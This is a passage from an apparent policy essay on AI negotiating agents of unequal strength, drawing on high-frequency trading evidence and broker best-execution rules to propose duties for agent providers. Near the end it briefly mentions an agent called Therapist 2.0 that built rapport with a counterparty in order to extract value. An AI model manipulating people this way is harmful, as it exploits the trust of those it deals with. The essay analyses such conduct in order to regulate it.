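In the basic trading models, informed traders only move money from one person to another. Stronger AI agents often increase the joint gains as well. Zhang and colleagues found that capability raised both the joint gains and the amount strong agents took from weak ones, and in Liang and Xu's experiment, better models wasted less of the surplus. Agents in both experiments had more to settle than a single price. If two agents have only a price to agree on and would agree anyway, better haggling cannot increase their joint gains.

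A capability gap between agents can reduce the two sides' combined gain. A third of Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations had no price that suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 9.5 percent of the time. This never happened when o3 sold to itself. Suppose a seller values a chair at $50, a buyer values it at $40, and the buyer's agent gets it for $35. The buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off.

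The prediction that strong agents leave the total unchanged is therefore wrong in many settings. But stronger agents could either raise or lower the total, and Struski and colleagues' efficient small model is a reason not to assume that a market of stronger agents always realises more.

### Does answering first pay?

Financial traders spend heavily on speed because a fast trader can act on news before others change their prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that speed also helps AI agents, apparently for a simpler reason. The study simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one of their proposals.

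The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first proposal, choosing the first contractor's in 60 percent of cases and the third's in 13.3 percent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions.

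Taking the first proposal did the customer no harm if the proposals were equally good. A related test in the same study used identical businesses, so we can't tell from the size of the bias how much money customers lost. More worryingly, when the researchers lengthened the list of search results from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44 percent with GPT-5, which they had set to reason as little as possible. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early proposal from one of them.

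The faster business wins the sale here even without knowing more than its competitors, because the customer's agent doesn't wait to compare offers. A more capable agent did not reliably protect its user, since some of the most capable models tested had a strong tendency to accept an offer without comparing.

Newer models may still favour the first proposal they receive. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book for customers, treats this effect as something a model must overcome before researchers can tell what it prefers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) reported that AI shoppers have a strong bias towards the option that comes first. But favouring the first option on a list is different from making a deal with the first business to reply. In Bansal and colleagues' trials, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results,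 yet both strongly favoured the first proposal. Repeating the response-speed test with late-2026 models would be a cheap way to check whether the effect persists.

Making the first offer can also help within a single negotiation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower average prices when the buyer proposed first. In Struski and colleagues' market, once one side had made an offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side nearly always opened at their limit, which gave away their whole gain. This pattern partly reversed with GPT-5.4-mini, so going first does not reliably help.

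### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Researchers could compare the trading and bargaining accounts by having agents of unequal capability trade laptops, some from a faulty batch. Both agents would get the same documents, which in one version would reveal the fault only through a serial number and in another would state plainly whether the laptop was faulty and how much that reduced its value. If the weaker agents lost money in the first version but not the second, their losses would come from misjudging the goods, as the trading models predict, whereas losses that remained in the second version would come from haggling.

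The researchers should also vary the cost of a fault separately from the surplus. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, if 30% of customers are informed, the uninformed lose $30 a trade when a laptop is worth either $400 or $200, but only $6 when it is worth either $320 or $280. A loss from poor haggling, by contrast, is a share of the surplus, so it should grow with the surplus and depend much less on the cost of a fault.

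The experiment should tell some of the weak agents that they face a stronger model, which would test both withdrawal and concealment. It should also vary users' deadlines and alternatives, and check that the agents act on them. Shah and colleagues' agents conceded more when their position was strong and less when it was weak, the opposite of what bargaining theory recommends. With such agents, a better alternative might fail to improve a user's terms only because the agent misused it.

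Both accounts are probably partly right. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament shows that buyers' shares can differ by 50 percentage points even when both sides have the same facts about the goods. We still lack a measurement of how much more a weak agent loses when the quality of the goods is hidden and only its counterpart can work it out.

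## What happened when fast algorithms traded against slower investors

The stock market is the best-documented market in which automated traders of unequal ability meet. Computers took over most of the work of human dealers from the 1990s on, and some firms' computers were much faster than others'. Exchanges record every order, so economists can measure traders' gains and losses far more precisely than they can yet measure those of AI agents.

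Economists call the fastest firms *high-frequency traders*. They buy and sell very often, hold shares only briefly and mostly trade with their own money. Their advantage is narrower than a stronger AI agent's, because a fast trader only has to react sooner than other traders and need not understand a company or haggle better than they do. Share trading is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence helps in a negotiation, though it is good evidence of what happens to everyone else when a few parties have a lasting advantage.

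### How a fast trader picks off a stale quote

Suppose a share is worth $50.00, and a market maker offers to buy one at $49.99 and sell one at $50.01. Public news then raises the value to $50.10. The market maker's computer and its rivals' computers all receive the news at the same moment, but the offer to sell at $50.01 is still on the exchange. The quote is now *stale*, and a race begins:

1. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel the quote.
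2. Rival firms send orders to buy at $50.01.
3. The exchange deals with these messages one at a time, in the order in which they arrive.
4. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gets a share worth $50.10 for $50.01, and the market maker loses 9 cents. If the cancellation arrives first, the rivals get nothing.

Traders call this "sniping" or "picking off" the quote. It can happen whenever one of several prices that normally move together changes before the others. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, for example, traders around the world race to snipe quotes for related shares and funds.

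The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's laptop market loses money because some customers know more, but here the market maker knows as much as its rivals. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame its losses on the design of exchanges. As long as an exchange handles messages one by one, some firm must come first and will profit, even if all the firms saw the same news at the same time on equally good equipment.

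Ordinary investors pay for this through the spread. Suppose nine of them each trade one share between one such jump in value and the next. The market maker quotes prices 1 cent either side of the share's value, so it collects 9 cents, which just covers its loss on one sniped quote.

A market maker too slow to win any race would therefore break even. A fast one could charge less and still profit, but it has no reason to. If it races against four equally fast rivals, it cancels its quote in time in one race out of five and makes 1.8 cents per jump on average. It could make the same 1.8 cents by giving up its own quotes and sniping someone else's. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) show in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that this is why the same spread can suit both slow and fast market makers.

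In this example, investors pay 9 cents per jump however fast the five fast firms are, and the firms share it. Now suppose faster equipment costs each firm 1 cent per jump. A firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do wins no races and earns nothing. So all five upgrade, and each keeps 0.8 cents per jump instead of 1.8. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by investing, whatever its rivals do, but all of them would be better off if none did.

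Trading firms have paid for undersea cables, microwave links between financial centres and space on the roofs of exchanges to trade faster. They measured this race in thousandths of a second around 2011, and in millionths or billionths by 2021.

### Spreads narrowed when quotes became automatic

Fast computers can also protect market makers, who can then charge less. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) tested this using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, clerks typed in the best available prices by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published each new price immediately, so trading algorithms could see the current price and respond to it.

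The exchange switched six large stocks to the new software on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. This staggered rollout let Hendershott and colleagues compare stocks that had the software with stocks that did not have it yet. Market-wide changes affected both groups, so those changes could not explain a difference between them.

Among the largest fifth of the 1,082 companies, electronic messages rose by about half, and quoted spreads narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 5 cents on a $1,000 trade. The *effective spread*, which compares the prices people paid with the midpoint between the two quotes, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, or about a twentieth.

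Market makers also offered fewer shares at the best price, but Hendershott and colleagues calculate that this probably didn't hurt people with large orders. With a given increase in algorithmic trading, a large buyer would pay a 10 percent narrower spread on about 96 percent of the order. The buyer would lose overall only if the spread on the remaining 4 percent more than tripled.

The savings came from smaller losses to better-informed traders, probably because algorithms could withdraw stale quotes in time. But market makers did not pass on all of these savings. Their revenue net of those losses rose, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to push it down. They suggest that good algorithms took time to build, so the first firms to have them faced few rivals.

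Spreads did not reliably change for the smallest two-fifths of companies. The exchange switched most of these last, which left little to compare, and algorithms may also have been less common in small stocks. The staggered dates make the results for large companies strong evidence that automation lowered costs. However, those results concern software replacing typists, so we can learn little from them about competition between machines whose speeds differ by a few microseconds.

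### Prices a few seconds ahead

High-frequency traders can also help other people by making prices more accurate, which economists call *price discovery*. In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2013), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan studied 120 American stocks in 2008 and 2009, using data in which Nasdaq had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. They used a statistical model to divide each price movement into a lasting part, which reflects new information, and a temporary part, which is noise. For instance, the price may dip when a large fund sells heavily and then recover.

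When the fast firms traded against other people's quotes, they tended to buy before lasting rises and during temporary dips, so their trades moved prices towards the right level. But those trades also hurt the people on the other side, who sold just before the price went up.

The fast firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead. A fund that trades all day may benefit from having the right price a few seconds sooner, but someone saving for retirement probably wouldn't gain much.

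The fast firms made money as a group, and the other traders lost it. Brogaard and colleagues estimate that the fast firms earned about 43 cents in revenue for every $10,000 they traded, before paying for equipment and staff. At Getco, one of the largest of these firms, costs took about two-thirds of revenue in those years.

These 26 firms already accounted for about 42 percent of trading in large companies' shares, so the data cannot show what trading would have cost without them. Brogaard and colleagues mention a study that comes closer. After an exchange changed its message fees, high-frequency traders became much less active. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2012) found that spreads then widened and trading became more expensive for retail investors and others. So the fast firms as a whole seem to have given other traders something of value, even though some of their profits came at those traders'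 expense.

### A race every minute in London

Ordinary trading records are of little use for studying sniping because they omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, used data that the regulator had obtained through its legal powers. The data contained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all, including the exchange's replies to failed orders.

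Aquilina and colleagues counted a race whenever two or more participants tried to trade or cancel a quote at the same price at almost the same instant, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Each company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

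Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth would have lost the winner money one second later. But there were very many races, so the profits added up. Aquilina and colleagues express the total as a tax of 0.42 basis points on all trading, or 0.53 basis points on trading outside races.

An investor who buys £10,000 of shares therefore loses about 50p to the races. The effective spread on the same purchase is about £3. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a market design without races, such as a batch auction, would make trading 17 percent cheaper. That estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, but it depends on market makers passing on their savings, and in New York in 2003 they kept some of them.

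London's 0.42 basis points and the 43 cents per $10,000 (0.43 basis points) that Brogaard and colleagues found in America measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. The American figure is all of the fast firms' revenue divided by those firms' own trading volume, while the London figure is the profits from races alone divided by everyone's trading volume.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. They extrapolate from nine weeks of trading on one London exchange, which is little data for a global total. The estimate also leaves out currencies, bonds and other markets where similar races take place.

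### Who pays and who collects

In London, the top six firms won 82 percent of the races. They did about 80 percent of the sniping by value but supplied only 42 percent of the quotes that got sniped, so on balance they took money from slower firms. The slower firms had to charge wider spreads to stay in business, which passed much of the cost on to investors.

Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that most of high-frequency traders' profits came from a group the researchers call opportunistic traders, but some came from institutions, small retail traders and slower market makers. The profits were also very steady. In August 2010, the median firm had an unusually high Sharpe ratio (a measure of return for the risk taken) of 4.5.

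Competition reduced such profits only slowly, if at all. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* that a firm did better when it moved up the speed ranking after paying for a better connection to the exchange. According to a draft of the paper, a few firms' large share of revenue and trading did not decline in five years. New entrants tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to give up. A firm's rank mattered as well as its raw speed, and making every firm faster does not change the ranking.

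Average costs also leave out the risk that a market fails when people need it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered the same afternoon. High-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse as other traders withdrew, according to research by Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) that Aldridge summarises.

Brogaard and colleagues' data seem more reassuring, since the fast firms supplied a slightly larger share of trading on the most volatile days. But a daily figure can hide a very bad half-hour, and their data stop at the end of 2009. Exchanges used to require market makers to stand ready to trade at all times. High-frequency traders have no such duty and can stop trading at any time.

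### Cheaper trading, with a toll

Trading became cheaper for the average investor, even though the fastest firms still take part of what investors pay. Suppose that buying £10,000 of shares cost £8 under human dealers and costs £3 now, of which 50p goes to firms that win races to trade first. The investor is £5 better off than before, but 50p worse off than in an equally modern market without races. Much of the argument about high-frequency trading comes from people making different comparisons.

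Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Replacing clerks and floor dealers with computers probably produced most of the savings, and shaving off the last few microseconds added very little. If so, investors could keep the savings without paying for the speed races.

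Trading can also become cheaper on average without becoming cheaper for everyone. The best recent evidence is from Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched in 2020 from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading, which rewards speed. Aldridge reports that a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

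One possible reason is that a narrow spread mainly helps people who trade immediately at the displayed price. Someone who leaves an order on the exchange unattended has in effect posted a quote, and when news arrives, a faster trader can trade against it at the outdated price before they cancel it. Whatever the reason, a market can improve by the usual measures while its slowest participants do worse.

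### Why bargainers may not share the savings

Investors benefited from automation largely because they could buy the same thing elsewhere. One share in a company is identical to another, everyone can see the best price, and several market makers compete to offer it. When market makers' costs fall, any of them can win business by quoting a slightly better price. A negotiated purchase may have none of these features.

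Suppose automation saves several shops $20 on each new laptop they sell. If they sell the same model at posted prices, a shop that keeps the $20 loses customers to shops that cut their prices, so the price falls by nearly $20. A seller who negotiates privately over a one-off item has no such rival. If that seller also saves $20 and the buyer normally gets 40 percent of the surplus, the price falls by only $8. It may not fall at all if the buyer's agent doesn't know about the saving and accepts the usual price.

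Exchanges also protect slow investors by making quotes open to anyone, which spreads the cost of sniping across all traders, at least where brokers have not sorted the orders beforehand. In a negotiation, a seller's agent can quote each buyer a different price, as o3 seemed to do in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, and the user with the weak agent then bears the whole loss.

This may help explain why the losses are so different in size. The London races cost investors about 0.005 percent of what they traded. Stanford HAI's low estimate is that buyers with weak agents overpay by 2 percent, which is nearly 400 times as much. The comparison is rough, since haggling badly and losing a race are different problems. But the small losses in share trading don't imply that losses from unequal bargaining will also be small.

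Sniping carries over to bargaining only where offers are binding. A market maker has to honour a quote until the exchange cancels it, while someone who advertises a games console for $150 can change their mind when a buyer calls. Sellers lose that chance when they let an agent accept offers without asking them. Suppose the manufacturer discontinues the console overnight and collectors start paying $400. If ten sellers' agents still have instructions to accept $150, a buyer's agent that picks up the news first can buy all ten consoles before their owners wake up, even if it is no better at haggling than the sellers' agents. Sellers could prevent most of this by having their agents check recent prices before accepting an offer.

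Some markets where people will use agents are fairly similar to share trading. A new phone is the same in every shop and its price is public, so even a weak agent can get a good deal if it compares prices. Aldridge places private bargaining between two parties at the opposite extreme, as the least transparent way to trade. A small supplier negotiating with Walmart's agent is near that extreme, because the contract is particular to the two firms, outsiders don't see the price, and the supplier may have no other customer of that size. Used cars are in between, since no two are quite alike but buyers can look up what similar ones cost.

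Agents could make private markets more like exchanges by collecting many quotes with little effort. But they would have to compare those quotes, and most of the customers' agents that Bansal and colleagues tested took the first proposal they received.

Losses in private bargaining would also be harder to measure. Aquilina and colleagues could find the London races only because a regulator had obtained records of the orders that failed. The equivalent records for bargaining are the offers an agent turned down and the deals it nearly made, and normally only the agent provider will have all of them.

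## The case for a duty of best execution on agent providers

An agent provider usually has the only complete record of how well its agents bargain, but it has little obligation to study that record for its users' benefit. Stockbrokers, by contrast, must seek good prices for their customers and check regularly whether customers are getting them, a duty called *best execution*. Project Deal suggests that users of AI agents need something similar, since its participants rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's.

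### What brokers owe their customers

In the United States, the main text is *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule from FINRA, the organisation that supervises brokers. The rule requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". How much diligence is reasonable depends on the type of security, the size of the order, how many markets the broker checked and how easily it could reach a quoted price.

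The duty therefore concerns effort as much as results. A broker that searched properly has not broken the rule just because the customer got a poor price.

A broker that doesn't examine every order separately must also review its results at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order. If it finds that other markets give materially better results, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. It still has the duty if it passes the orders to another firm. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), a request for industry comment on updating the guidance on this rule, adds that a broker may not limit the comparison to markets it already uses. The notice traces the duty partly to the common law of agency, under which anyone who acts for another person owes that person loyalty.

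The European Union's version is Article 27 of MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms. Firms must take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for a client, considering price, costs, speed and the likelihood that the trade goes through. For retail clients, price and costs together normally decide what counts as best. If a client asks, the firm must also be able to show that it followed its own published policy. A user whose AI agent sold a bicycle for $38 currently has no equivalent right to an explanation.

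### The best price on display

Brokers' results are easy to measure because shares have a public benchmark, the *national best bid and offer*. It consists of the highest price displayed by any buyer on a US exchange and the lowest displayed by any seller. If three exchanges display offers to sell a share at $50.01, $50.02 and $50.03, the national best offer is $50.01. A customer who pays $50.00 has saved a cent against the benchmark, a saving brokers call *price improvement*, and one who pays $50.02 has done a cent worse.

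FINRA warns that matching the best displayed price may not satisfy the duty of best execution, particularly for small orders, because trading firms often offer better prices that they don't display.

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also requires published statistics. Under its Rule 605, exchanges and *wholesalers* (large trading firms that fill most small investors' orders away from the exchanges) report every month how their prices compared with the benchmark. In 2024 the SEC voted to extend these reports to brokers with at least 100,000 customers.

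Requiring publication has a mixed record, though. The EU made trading venues publish detailed reports on execution quality, then suspended the requirement in 2021, partly because hardly anyone was downloading them. If agent providers had to publish similar reports, the most likely readers would be regulators, journalists and comparison sites, and few users would see them.

The American benchmark may soon matter a little less. Since 2005, Rule 611 has stopped markets from trading at prices worse than the best automated quotes on other exchanges. In June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose scrapping the rule, according to *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'* (Gillison, 2026). *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that, according to a senior SEC official, the repeal will probably come in the first quarter of 2027.

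Brokers would still owe best execution without Rule 611, and data services would still publish the national best bid and offer. But FINRA is asking what else could serve as a benchmark, such as an average price over a short period. It is also asking how brokers judge their results overnight and in other markets that have no consolidated quote. Anyone designing a duty for AI agents would have to answer much the same question about how to judge results without such a quote.

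### The rule the SEC withdrew

In December 2022 the SEC proposed its own best-execution rule, which would have stood alongside FINRA's and made the American duty more detailed. According to the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), all brokers would have needed detailed policies and procedures, with extra ones for certain trades with retail customers, and would have had to review and document their work. The SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others in June 2025. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Execution* (2025), any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

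American brokers therefore still work under FINRA's rule, the law of agency and the general ban on securities fraud. These apply in full when a broker uses AI to handle orders, because FINRA treats AI like any other tool. FINRA's rule covers only securities, so it would not apply to an agent negotiating the price of a bicycle. Agency law might apply, but it does not require quarterly tests or published statistics.

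### Identical orders, different prices

The best test of whether the duty works is to send the same order through several brokers at once. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) placed about 85,000 such orders through six accounts at five brokers. Miller (2022) reports in *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* that they used their own money to avoid any conflict of interest and lost about $23,000.

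The average cost of buying shares and selling them again, before commissions, ranged from 0.07 percent in the best account to 0.46 percent in the worst, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares. The wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Differences in what the wholesalers paid brokers for their orders did not explain the gap.

All of these brokers owed their customers best execution, but even the one with the worst prices may have complied. FINRA's rule requires a broker to compare the markets available to it, but not to compare itself with other brokers, so a broker that gets poor prices from every wholesaler could pass its own review. A duty for agent providers could easily have the same flaw. A provider with a weak model might contact many sellers, negotiate badly with all of them and conclude that it had found the best terms available.

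Even the comparison that FINRA does require seems to change little. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) used 150,000 trades to compare the wholesalers that each broker dealt with. Some wholesalers were persistently more expensive, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers on past performance reduced trading costs by 34 percent.

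That seems like a strong case for a stricter rule, but Huang and colleagues were more cautious in a 2023 letter to the SEC. They wrote that tougher requirements to justify unchanged routing could help, but that more active routing might also make prices worse overall. A simulation can assume that wholesalers will keep quoting the same prices, but they might not if every broker moved its orders each quarter.

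Enforcement has worked better against a broker that barely checked its execution quality. In December 2020, the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay $65 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that Robinhood had failed for years to review its execution properly, and that poor prices had cost its customers $34.1 million even after allowing for the commissions they saved. Robinhood's own 2019 analysis showed that most orders for more than 100 shares would have done better at a rival that charged about $5 a trade.

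Customers of a free service therefore often paid more than they would have with one that charged a fee, and the difference did not appear on any bill. Free AI agents could create the same problem. The SEC was able to estimate the harm, however, because it could compare Robinhood's prices with those at other brokers.

Nobody can say how much worse prices would be without the duty, since American brokers have had a written rule since 1968 and there is no similar group without one to compare them with. The evidence suggests that the duty deters gross neglect but doesn't get every customer a price close to the best available.

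### A version for AI agents

Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with brokers in their account of Project Swap. They mention the stockbroker's duty to seek the best available price and the exams that brokers and advisers must pass. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

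An equivalent of best execution would require an agent provider to do roughly four things:

1. Make a reasonable effort to get good terms, which would usually mean contacting several sellers, comparing their offers and staying within the user's limits.
2. Test its agents at least every quarter for each kind of deal they handle, compare them with other providers' agents, and fix or explain any large shortfall.
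3. Publish the results in a standard form.
4. Tell users which model is representing them, and tell them again when it changes.

The duty to compare offers could bring the quickest improvement. Most of the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace accepted the first proposal they received, which a broker's supervisor would probably consider a failure of diligence. A provider could fix this without a better model by having its software wait for three quotes.

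Disclosing only the model's name would help less. A bicycle seller who learns that Haiku 4.5 is handling the sale can't tell what this costs them unless someone has published Haiku's negotiation results. But if a provider didn't have to name the model, it could advertise its best model's results and quietly use a cheaper one when its computers were busy. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the 2025 car and phone negotiations, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, and that this might require new policy.

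The duty should also allow for users who want something other than the best price. Under FINRA's rule, a broker that receives an unprompted instruction to use a particular market doesn't have to look for a better one. An agent told to sell a bicycle to the neighbour for $45 should likewise be free to do so.

Providers might abuse this freedom by writing the instruction themselves. FINRA has noticed brokers adding blanket clauses to account agreements that treat customers' orders as giving the broker discretion over time and price, even when customers expect an immediate trade. If agent providers could similarly declare in their terms of service that every user accepts whatever deal the agent reaches, the duty would protect almost nobody.

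Some scholars want a broader duty of loyalty, of which best execution would be one part. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust them with personal information and cannot check what they do with it. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that people expect loyalty from a professional adviser and may assume the same of an AI system, even one designed partly to serve someone else. It therefore recommends that designers consider loyalty from the start.

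This argument seems stronger for bargaining agents than for most other software, because a user tells the agent the highest price they would pay, which is what the other side would most like to know, and then lets it sign the deal.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to Balkin's idea. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and a company that earns its money by exploiting users' data can't easily be loyal to those users too. The objection applies less to a provider that relies on subscriptions than to one that also runs a marketplace or sells advertising. It is also a reason to prefer specific duties, such as quarterly tests, to a general promise of loyalty.

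### A used bicycle has no best price

The main objection to best execution for agents is that most things people haggle over have no national best bid and offer. If an agent buys a used bicycle for $68, there may be no other bicycle quite like it and no public record of what the seller would have accepted. A regulator can't prove $68 was too much, and a provider can always say it was the best price available.

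The duty already applies to securities with the same problem, which weakens the objection. Many bonds trade rarely and have no continuous public quote. FINRA tells brokers to be especially careful with securities that have little price information. Brokers must have a written procedure for judging the price, look at earlier trades and generally ask other firms for quotes. European rules also require firms to check that the price of a custom-made product is fair, if possible by comparing it with similar products.

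For the bicycle, this would mean looking up recent sale prices for similar models and writing to one or two other sellers. These checks would catch an agent that paid $68 when a similar bicycle in good condition was on sale nearby for $50. They wouldn't establish the best price or show much about how well the agent haggled.

A provider could measure how well its agent haggles by re-running the negotiation with a different agent. Anthropic has shown that this is practical: it ran parallel markets in Project Deal and re-ran each trading floor dozens of times in Project Swap.

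Suppose a provider wants to test the agent that paid $68 for the bicycle, when the user would have paid up to $80. The provider sets up a simulated seller with the original advertisement. It doesn't know the lowest price the real seller would have accepted, so it uses plausible minimums such as $40, $50 and $60. It then runs 100 negotiations with the user's agent and 100 with a strong *reference agent*, giving both agents the user's original instructions.

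The buyer gains $80 minus the price if there is a deal and nothing if there isn't. The results might look like this, with a stubborn third agent added for comparison:

| | Deals out of 100 | Average price | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent | 95 | $66 | $13.30 |
| Reference agent | 90 | $60 | $18.00 |
| Stubborn agent | 55 | $58 | $12.10 |

The user's agent falls $4.70 short of the reference agent. The stubborn agent is the worst of the three for the buyer because it loses so many deals, even though it gets the lowest prices and would have ranked first in a test based only on price.

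A shortfall is less likely to be due to chance if it is averaged over many runs. If a buyer's gain typically varies by about $10 between runs (its standard deviation), the difference between two averages of 100 runs has a standard error of about $1.40. A shortfall of $4.70 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten runs in each average, the standard error would be about $4.50, and chance could easily produce the same shortfall.

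The test measures the agent's average performance on bicycles, which is what a quarterly review needs. A provider wouldn't have to repeat it for every sale, which keeps the cost down. The buyer could not use the result to prove that paying $68 in the actual sale was a mistake, because even the reference agent would probably pay that price some of the time.

The test's greatest weakness is the simulated seller. If that seller concedes more easily than real people, the test will favour agents that bully. A provider that builds its own simulated sellers could also train its agents to beat them, or choose a weak reference agent. An outside body would therefore have to choose the sellers and the reference agent, keep the sellers secret and replace them regularly.

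The simulation also has to include faulty goods. As described, the test counts a $60 purchase as a $20 gain even if the frame is cracked and the bicycle is worth $10. Some advertisements should contain clues to a hidden fault, and the score should use the bicycle's actual value to the buyer. Otherwise, the test won't measure the losses that the trading models predict.

Another possible benchmark is the price that bargaining theory predicts, which Liang and Xu used to audit agents in their supply contracts. This works in a laboratory, where the researchers set how much each side loses by waiting. In a real sale, the predicted price depends heavily on how long each side can wait, which a regulator can't observe. A provider accused of paying too much could therefore claim that its user had been in a hurry.

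Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check for loss-making contracts. This is only a minimum standard, but it is much easier to run and needs no estimate of the other side's limit, so there is little reason to wait for a perfect benchmark before requiring it.

### What loyalty costs the other side

A broker that finds a better displayed price for a share is choosing among existing offers, but an agent that negotiates a better deal often does so at the other person's direct expense.

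If the duty leads the providers on both sides to upgrade, the effects on price may nearly cancel, as they did in Project Deal, while both users pay for more expensive models. A regulator could limit this waste by being stricter about searching for sellers, spotting faults and avoiding errors than about haggling over the last few dollars.

The duty could do the most harm where it covers only one side. A small supplier that answers Walmart's agent by email, or uses a cheap agent, would face a stronger opponent and get no help. Stanford HAI reports that sellers with weak agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit in the 2025 trials, compared with negotiations between equals. Many of the people most at risk from strong agents have no agent, so a duty on providers wouldn't protect them.

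Project Swap is somewhat reassuring. According to Colliander, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to care also about whether everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus had six times that effect. Telling an agent to be loyal to its user alone may therefore matter much less than giving it a better model. But a book swap can easily leave both people happier, whereas in a negotiation over the price of a bicycle, every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

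Lawyers have long had to represent one side without mistreating the other. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which declined to comment, had consulted law firms about how agents should negotiate. Citing that report, Colliander writes that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side.

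Lawyers' rules are clearer about honesty than about fairness. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states have largely adopted, forbid lawyers to lie to the other side about a material fact. According to the official commentary, estimates of price or value and a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement don't normally count as material facts, and lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side.

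If AI agents followed these rules, the bicycle seller's agent could say that its user won't take less than $60 when the true limit is $40, but it could not say that the frame is sound if it knew about a crack. This distinction is roughly right, because bluffing about a private value mostly affects who gets the surplus, while lying about a common value can leave the buyer worse off than with no deal. The agent could still keep quiet about the crack unless some other law required it to disclose it. The trading models predict losses from that kind of silence, so rules for agents may need to be stricter than those for lawyers and require an agent to disclose any serious fault it knows about.

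Lawyers also have a rule for dealing with people who have no lawyer. They must not pretend to be neutral, and if the person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice they may give is to get a lawyer. This rule would translate well to agents. An agent chatting with a lone seller should make clear that it works for the buyer and shouldn't offer friendly advice about what the bicycle is worth. The rule would constrain an agent like Therapist 2.0, which built rapport in order to extract value.

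None of this requires a lawyer to accept a worse deal for a client so that the other side does better. An agent that did this would be doing it at its user's expense. If it could have bought the bicycle for $55 but settled at $60 because an equal split seemed fair, its user lost $5, and under a strict duty of best execution the provider would have to explain why.

However, the user could agree to this in advance. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to the Financial Times report that Colliander describes. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user while negotiating. The document could let users choose between the lowest price and a fair one. Most people would probably sign the standard version without reading it closely, so the provider's wording would largely determine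 how hard their agents bargain.

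## The case for limits on selling and sorting customers' orders

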